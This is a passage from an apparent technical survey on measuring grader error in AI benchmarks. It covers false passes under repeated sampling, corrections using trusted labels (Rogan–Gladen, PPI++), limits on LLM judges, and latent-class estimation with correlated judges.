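Developers can also use repeated attempts in practice, by generating many programs, running unit tests on each, and keeping one that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of this method, used as many as 10,000 attempts per problem and warned that tests sometimes accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

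Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of repeated tries on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They had each model try until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set of tests. More tries raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. So even with unlimited tries, the rate of correct programs can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single try.

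They also found that programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be correct than those that pass early. A simplified model in their appendix, with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows why. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets 87% of its attempts right on those and 13% right on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. About 16% of the programs that pass on the first try are then wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Most easy tasks pass early, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which the language model writes many wrong programs, and some of these pass the tests.

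In this example, the third try adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two tries. In the actual experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten even when computation was free. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was at most five for all four models shown.

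In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) extended this work to more benchmarks and graders, and found that the specificity of a set of tests varies with the model being graded. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The pattern was almost perfectly consistent across 17 models. Specificity falls as models improve, evidently because better models' mistakes are harder to detect.

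Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weak models' *passing* programs are wrong, while Iyengar found that a larger share of strong models' *wrong* programs pass. These can both be true if, for example, the weak model is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time. Out of 100 programs from each, about one of the weak model's 90 wrong programs passes, so it has one false pass among 11 passes. Three of GPT-4o's 10 wrong programs pass, so it has three among 93.

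Varied effort is also harder to learn from if better elicitation makes a model's mistakes more plausible, because the score will then rise partly because the grader accepts more of them. For graders that give a numerical rating instead of a verdict, Iyengar reduced this problem by adjusting the passing threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models passed more often than the weaker model's under 16 of 19 such graders, but this fell to 9 of 19 after the adjustment. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, and setting one this way requires knowing which answers are correct.

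Asking more judges does not reliably reduce grader error. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced that rate by a quarter.

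The passes most in need of checking are those that took many tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which deals with selecting solutions for training models in mathematics, contains a formula for the share of a task's passes that are false. In the notation used here, it is

(1 − θ)(1 − q0) / p

where θ and p now refer to repeated tries at one task, and the grader accepts all correct answers. With a grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers, a task that passes on one try in ten has a true success rate of about 5%, and nearly half of its passes are false. If it passes on one try in twenty, the grader's errors are enough to explain every pass, and the model may never have solved it. When human experts re-marked a sample of solutions that had passed, they too found more false passes among tasks that had needed more tries. LLM judges re-marking the solutions underestimated the problem.

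## Measuring grader error with trusted labels

Trusted labels can provide information about grader error that the benchmark scores lack. The developer takes a sample of answers, asks people to review each one carefully, and treats their verdicts as the truth. If the grader passed 90 of 100 answers that the reviewers found correct, its sensitivity q1 is about 0.9. If it rejected 70 of 100 answers that they found wrong, its specificity q0 is about 0.7.

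That leaves only θ unknown in the score equation. To find it, the developer subtracts the 1 − q0 that a model with no correct answers would score, and divides the rest by the grader informativeness J:

θ = (p − (1 − q0)) / J = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, a score of 60% gives θ = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

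The formula can also give impossible results. With the same grader, a score of 25% would imply a true success rate of −8%. Lee and colleagues replace such negative estimates with zero. A slightly negative result can occur by chance, but a very negative one suggests that the error rates were measured on answers unlike those in the test.

### How many labels it takes

The reviewers see only a sample, so q1 and q0 are uncertain, and the corrected score inherits that uncertainty. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, Lee and colleagues' 95% margin of error is

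±1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J

Here n is the number of answers the grader marked, m0 is the number of labelled wrong answers and m1 is the number of labelled right ones. Running an automatic grader on more answers usually costs little, so n can be made large enough that the first term is close to zero. The other two terms shrink only if people label more answers. With 100 labels of each kind, the example above gives a true success rate of 50%, plus or minus about 9 points.

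Lee and colleagues simulated this grader with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true success rate, except at a few values of that rate where the grader's errors canceled. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

A weak grader makes the margin much wider. Here are three graders marking a model with θ = 50%, again with 100 labels of each kind and a very large test:

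| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Score | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 50% | ±3 points |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 60% | ±9 points |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 60% | ±22 points |

This is partly because an error rate near one half is harder to estimate than one near zero, but mostly because dividing by J more than triples any remaining error when J is 0.3. With the weakest grader, the developer would need nearly six times as many labels to get the margin back down to 9 points.

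She can save some labels by choosing what to label. If the model gets most answers wrong, specificity matters most, because most of the grader's verdicts are on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, say, ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates, then divide the remaining labels so that

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − q0) / (1 − q1) ]

For a model with a true success rate of 10%, the grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 gives a score of 36%, and the rule allocates about 151 labels to wrong answers and 49 to right ones. The margin is then 11 points, compared with 13.5 for an even split. But nobody knows which answers are right until someone has reviewed them, and finding 49 right answers from this model would take about 490 reviews. The developer could use another model's answers or write some herself, but then she has to assume that the grader's error rates are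 the same on those answers.

She could also ignore the grader and rely on the reviewers alone. If they labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the model with θ = 50%, her estimate of its true success rate would have a margin of error of 7 points, compared with 9 points if she used the same labels to correct the grader. Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected score is more precise than the reviewers' labels alone. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, and a model that is right half the time, both rates have to be above about 85%. If both are 95%, the corrected score is more precise for any θ between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two replies is better, was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini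 was accurate enough.

### Using labels and verdicts together

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to learn about the grader. It ignores how many of the reviewed answers were right, although that is direct evidence about θ. *Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses both. The reviewers label a random sample of the test answers, and the grader marks all of them. The estimate is

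θ ≈ reviewers' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the reviewers pass 52% of the sample, while the grader passes 62% of it and 60% of all answers. The sample was apparently a little easier than the whole test, so the estimate should be a little below 52%, by an amount that depends on the weight λ. The original method uses λ = 1, which gives 50%. A later version called PPI++ picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.63, which gives 50.7%. With 200 labels, the margin of error is 7 points using the reviewers alone, 6 with λ = 1 and 5.5 with the best λ. If the grader is useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate is just the reviewers' pass rate.

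Researchers disagree about which method to use when the labelled answers differ from the tested ones. Suppose the developer reuses labels from an older model that was right 75% of the time. The grader from the example correctly passes 67.5% of that model's answers and wrongly passes 7.5%, for a total of 75%. Its errors cancel, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 leaves a new model's score of 60% unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses q1 and q0, which haven't changed, and gives the correct accuracy of 50%. Lee and colleagues simulated this situation by keeping the tested model at 50% and varying the share of right answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

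Their simulation assumes, however, that the grader has the same error rates on both sets of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that this assumption is often false, and prefers PPI++ with labels on each model's own answers. Fiedler also shows that if PPI++ uses another model's labels, it is unbiased under Lee and colleagues' assumption only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, this again gives 75% + (60% − 75%)/0.6 = 50%.

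The choice between PPI++ and the Rogan–Gladen correction depends mainly on where the labels come from. If they cover a random sample of the tested answers, both methods are valid and PPI++ is more precise. If they come from somewhere else, the developer needs the Rogan–Gladen correction, which works only if the grader's error rates on the labeled answers also hold for the tested answers.

### Why an LLM judge can at best halve the labels

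Reviewers are expensive, and developers hope that LLM judges will replace most of their work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision, however many answers it marks. The result assumes that the judge's accuracy, meaning how often its verdicts are correct, and the model's accuracy θ are both at least 50%.

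The proof has two steps. The first concerns ρ², the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth, which is the share of the variation in the truth that the verdicts explain. With a very large test, PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as the reviewers alone would need for the same precision. In the earlier example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels with PPI++ give the same precision as 320 without it. Dorner and colleagues used the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, to show that no unbiased method can do better with right/wrong verdicts and a random sample of labels.

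The second step is to show that ρ² can't be above one half. A judge that passed everything would agree with the truth a fraction θ of the time. If the real judge agrees no more often than that, rejecting answers was no more accurate than passing them would have been, so at least half of the answers it rejects must be right. At least half of the answers it passes must also be right, or its total agreement would be below 50%.

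When a share x of a group of answers is right, the variance within the group is x(1 − x). If x is at least one half, this is at least (1 − x)/2, half the share of wrong answers. Averaging over the passed and rejected answers, the variance left after seeing the verdict is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2. The original variance was θ(1 − θ), which is less than 1 − θ, so at least half of it remains and has to be dealt with using the labels.

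For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers correct, and a strict judge rejects the 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones. The judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The answers it passes are all correct, so they don't need checking, but half of those it rejects are correct too. Using the verdicts reduces the variance from 0.09 to 0.05, which cuts the number of labels needed by 44%.

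Dorner and colleagues then calculated the greatest possible saving on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as the answer key. The labels were worth less than twice their number, often much less, except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, to slightly above two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

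The limit is less strict when grading is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, PPI++ can make each trusted label worth up to eight. A judge may well be that accurate when it compares whole numbers with a reference answer, but probably isn't when it marks a new model's research without one, and new models are the ones developers most want to evaluate. The theorem also applies to human graders, so labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace many expert labels either.

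### When the errors differ between models

If a grader has the same error rates on every model, the better model gets the higher expected score, but otherwise it may not. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 for both models, but the grader finds model B's mistakes harder to spot:

| | True success rate | Specificity | Score | Score corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.7 | 60% | 50% |
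| Model B | 45% | 0.6 | 62.5% | 54.2% |

B is worse than A but scores higher. If the developer has labels only for A and uses A's error rates to correct both scores, B's false lead grows from 2.5 points to 4.2, because the correction divides the lead by A's J. Correcting B's score with B's own specificity of 0.6 would give 45%, the correct value.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. This happens when every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, and more. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions, and its answers serve as the key. A model that gets those 80 and 5 of the others right scores 95, because its 15 mistakes match the judge's. A better model that gets those 80 and 15 of the others right scores 85.

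High agreement with people doesn't rule out such problems. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's success rate by five points, and the direction can differ between models. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, such a judge's scores reliably rank two models only if the models' true success rates differ by more than ten points. Leading models usually differ by much less.

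Fiedler found a reversed ranking in real data. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and two LLM judges marked the answers. Gemma was truly better by 4.8 points. These are the estimates of its lead, in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
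| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared labels roughly doubled or tripled the error and gave an interval that clearly excluded the true value. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. Correcting with separate labels no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but J was so close to zero on Gemma's answers that the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and one of its two intervals excluded the true value.

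Fiedler therefore recommends that developers estimate J separately for each model and report the difference, with an interval, before they share labels. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Gemma was truly ahead in mathematics by only 0.3 points, but shared labels still put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true difference.

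The check also requires labels for every model, so it uses up much of the labeling effort it is meant to help save. A developer can recover some of that effort if she later evaluates the same models on similar questions, but she has to label a new model's answers before she knows whether the old error rates apply to it.

### When the error rates are known only within limits

With only a few labels, a developer may learn little more than that a grader's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* presents a method for this situation that estimates θ, q1 and q0 together. It finds the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but allows only error rates within set limits. Without those limits, estimating from a few labels can produce implausible error rates.

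The researchers use the labels to limit each error rate to a range that contains the true value with 75% probability. If the grader passed 9 of 10 right answers, its sensitivity has to be between about 71% and 94%. If it passed 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%.

Limits reduce random error, but they also bias the estimate if the true rate lies outside them. The researchers analysed this trade-off for the simplest case, in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. The random error shrinks as she collects more data, but the bias from a wrong value stays. A slightly wrong value can therefore be better than none when labels are scarce, but worse when they are plentiful. An error in sensitivity does more damage when the model is mostly right, and an error in specificity does more when it is mostly wrong.

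In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with alternatives such as PPI++, which reduces the typical error by only about 5%. The gain was larger when the researchers first grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates separately in each group. The mean squared error was then up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, which reduces the typical error by about 16%. The improvement was greatest with few labels.

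The method still needs some labels from the model under test. Without them, a developer who knows only limits on the error rates can estimate a range for θ but not a single value.

### What the labels measure

All these methods estimate how many answers the reviewers would accept. If the reviewers are wrong, the correction reproduces their mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right and the grader marks all 100 correctly, but the reviewers reject 5 of the right answers. Judged by the reviewers' labels, the grader seems to have passed 5 of 55 wrong answers. Its apparent specificity is 0.91, and the correction turns an accurate score of 50% into 45%.

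Reviewers can also judge different things and all be right. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, engineers checked whether the tests matched the task descriptions and found many tests that rejected working code. But code that passes good tests can still be something nobody would want to add to a project.

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 compared the two standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged, meaning added to the project, without further work. Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. Treating METR's verdicts as trusted labels gives two different sets of error rates for the same tests:

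| What the reviewers asked | Right answers | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the core function work? | 3 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
| Could the project merge it as it stands? | 0 of 15 | none to count | 4 of 15 |

The tests were nearly perfect by the first standard, but by the second they passed more than a quarter of the bad submissions. Their sensitivity by the second standard is unknown because no submission counted as good under that standard. The sample is tiny, but the tests are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the reviewers counted as right.

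The four submissions that passed weren't mergeable, but they still had some value. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original tasks. Those estimates are rough, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR put little effort into elicitation, so a better scaffold might have produced mergeable code.

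The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the stricter standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and listed what would make them reject a solution. A solution that breaks any of these *blocking* rules gets zero. Other solutions earn points for each further criterion they meet, so a FrontierCode score is an average of points, not the share of mergeable solutions.

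One task asks for a function that prints warnings, to be used throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function prints, and a blocking rule forbids this approach. The grader rejected the answer, which was an error if truth means that the program works, but not if it means that a maintainer would accept the code.

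FrontierCode's creators also look for both kinds of grader error before releasing a task. Each task's writer tries to get a bad solution past the grader, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see if the grader rejects it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than older benchmarks, but they say in one place that this figure covers only false passes and in another that it covers all errors. People wrote the criteria, but language models apply some of them, for example by judging code quality or adapting tests to the names a solution uses. The scores therefore still contain some LLM-judge error. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to measure the error rates.

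Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard further in October. These are some of the scores at launch, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

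In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% on the new version for Claude Fable 5.2. SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on the old version and lower on the new one. This could be because the new version has 43% more blocking rules and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, not just where the user reported it. But the tasks are also larger and come from more projects, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The scores don't show how much of the drop comes from stricter grading and how much from harder work.

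Epoch AI's tests on its own work raise the same question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard expected of a human colleague. The November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met that standard. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

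One explanation is that people noticed faults in GPT-6.2 Astra's work that automatic graders miss. But the tasks also differed, and two models with the same average on an index can be good at different things. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores for their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, of 166 and 164 overall but 164 and 167 on software engineering. Two models with equal overall scores could therefore score differently on tasks with little mathematics, even if neither the people nor the automatic graders made any errors.

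*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on this mix of tasks, although it did badly at software engineering.

Hand grading doesn't always produce a gap either. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Chance may also have played a part, since that round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If one model fails a task completely and the other gets full marks, that task alone moves the gap by nine points. To find out how much of the 17 points comes from grading, people would have to regrade the two models' answers to the index's benchmarks and compare their verdicts with the automatic ones.

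## Estimating grader error without trusted labels

Reviewing answers by hand is expensive, and on some tasks even experts can't be sure which answers are right. Doctors have the same problem with diseases that no test detects perfectly. Medical statisticians found a partial solution. If several imperfect graders mark the same answers, we can use the pattern of where they agree and disagree to estimate how often each one is wrong.

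### What three graders can reveal

Suppose three graders mark the same answers from one model. Each answer receives one of eight combinations of verdicts, from three passes to three rejections. The eight shares add up to 1, so the developer observes seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true success rate θ and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Three is the smallest number of graders for which the data catch up with the unknowns, according to a review of such methods by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*:

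| Graders | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

The calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the truth. Among right answers, a rejection by one grader must not make a rejection by another any more likely, and the same goes for passes among wrong answers. Two graders can then agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the answer is right. Their excess agreement c12 is the share of answers that both pass, minus the share that both would pass if their verdicts were unrelated. It equals

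c12 = θ(1 − θ) · J1 · J2

where J1 and J2 are the two graders' informativeness. Three graders give three such figures, plus a three-way one, T. To calculate T, count a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0, subtract each grader's pass rate, multiply the three results for each answer, and average over the answers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give its value as θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) · J1 · J2 · J3. Combining the four figures removes the graders altogether:

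T² / (c12 · c13 · c23) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

The left side can be calculated from the verdicts alone. If it is 1/6, θ is either 60% or 40%. The verdicts alone can't determine which, because they would be identical if right and wrong were swapped. The developer therefore has to assume that every grader is better than chance, meaning that every J is above 0. A negative T then means that θ is 60%, and the graders' error rates follow from the remaining equations.

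Most people use an algorithm from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which also works with more than two grades. It starts with a guess about which answers are right, such as the majority verdict, and calculates each grader's error rates as if the guess were true. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a *latent-class* method because the true class of each answer is not observed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to LLM judges and uses the majority vote to decide which of the two classes to call "right".

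In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickened lung linings. The method estimates that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. The estimated miss rates have margins of error of 22 to 34 percentage points because so few men had the condition. A developer would have the same trouble estimating a grader's specificity from a model that rarely gives wrong answers.

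### Two graders and two models

Two graders are enough if they mark two models. Each model adds three observed frequencies, six in total. If each grader's error rates are the same on both models, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two true success rates. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves the resulting equations, assuming, as before, that errors are independent given the truth and that the graders are better than chance. The two models must also differ in their true success rates, since otherwise the second adds no new information.

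Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates, made without data on who was ill, were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 sanatorium patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

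The assumption of equal error rates is harder to defend for LLM judges. In Fiedler's biology example, both judges were far less informative about Gemma's answers than about Qwen's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. The overstatement was largest for models from its own developer. Choosing one strong and one weak model, as the Hui–Walter method requires, makes unequal error rates more likely.

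### When graders share their mistakes

Independence is the most fragile assumption. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, and that three graders all pass the same 10 wrong answers and otherwise never err. All three then pass the same 70 answers and reject the same 30. The method estimates a success rate of 70% and no grader error, when the true success rate is 60% and each grader's specificity is 75%.

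Three perfect graders would give the same verdicts to a model with 70 right answers, so no calculation from the verdicts could distinguish the two cases. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help. With four or more graders there are more equations than unknowns, and Walter and Irwig suggest using the extra equations to test whether the independence assumption fits the data. But a fourth grader who passed the same 10 wrong answers would also agree with the others every time, and the assumption would fit perfectly.

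If a perfect grader replaces one of the three, he rejects those 10 answers, but the method's estimate is still 70%. The two graders who share the mistake still appear to make no errors, while the perfect grader appears to wrongly reject 10 of 70 right answers, which gives him an estimated sensitivity of 86%. Walter and Irwig warn that shared errors make error rates look too low, and that a grader who seems less skilled than the rest may simply not share their mistakes.

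Graders' errors can be correlated even if the graders have nothing in common, because some answers are harder to mark. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, in which LLM judges decide whether an AI agent completed a web task. The three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If one judge wrongly rejects a run, it is probably a long one, so the others are likely to reject it too. Applying the method separately to short and long runs would remove this source of correlation, but the judges' errors were still correlated among runs of similar length.

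The developer could model the correlation, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does for repeated judgments, but this adds unknowns and so needs more data or further assumptions. Ameur and colleagues instead allow for any correlation up to a stated limit. In a simulation with a true success rate of 52.5%, the method that assumes independence gave 50.2%. Setting the limit to the simulated judges' actual dependence gave a range of 41% to 60%. The limit can't be determined from the verdicts, so it has to come from another source, such as human labels. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend having people check a random sample of answers wherever possible and using the panel of judges only as a supplementary analysis. In another of their simulations, stronger dependence raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points,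 while checking 10% of the answers kept the average error at 1 point or less.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) drops the independence assumption and looks for every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the verdicts. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 answers, they can't both be more than 85% accurate. This method can flag a problem when judges disagree, but it can't rule out any level of accuracy when the judges all give the same verdicts.

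### How correlated LLM judges are

LLMs make the same mistakes much more often than independent graders would. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

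A common way to describe a panel's correlation is to convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the truth. The correlation among the judges was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

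The task partly explains this, since people also disagree about many of these sentences. By the same formula, ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, if annotators are interchangeable. But the LLM panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known winners.

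Kohli also tested the Dawid–Skene algorithm on these panels. On the main dataset, its labels were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote. If the judges had been independent, majority voting should have reached about 94% on the first dataset and 96% on the second.

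More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

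Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent information, with eleven judges providing about as much as 3.8 independent judges would. But a panel with less independent information can still be right more often. A majority of the eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Using a different kind of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a "decision model". Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

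Repeated runs of one judge form the most correlated kind of panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers in LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead them. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of the same Qwen3 judge, and at 0.66 to 0.71 between runs of the same MiniMax judge. For the smallest Qwen3 model, taking the majority verdict of five runs instead of using one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This judge also violates the assumption that graders are better than chance, which is 50% here.

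### Replacing the judge

When developers upgrade a judge, scores can change even though the models' answers haven't. Suppose a new judge passes 66 of 100 answers where the old one passed 60. The six extra passes may be right answers that the old judge rejected or wrong answers that the new judge accepted. Reading only the answers on which the two judges disagree would settle this. It takes much less work than reviewing every answer, but it misses errors that both judges make.

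Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger judges are better. They took four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, and compared each model with the next in its series on three sets of paired answers, making 18 comparisons in all. Only two showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a clear difference, and no judge was the best on every dataset. The more accurate judges were generally less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

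Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate. The second-smallest Qwen3 model, paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1, reached 89.7% accuracy. GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%, so the weaker judge may have just adopted its verdicts. The software didn't record which verdicts it had failed to read and filled in by default, so the researchers don't credit the improvement to the debate.

### Harsh graders and weak models

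Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark different candidates. In educational testing, *rater models* describe each verdict as the result of three things:

log-odds of a pass = ability − task difficulty − grader severity

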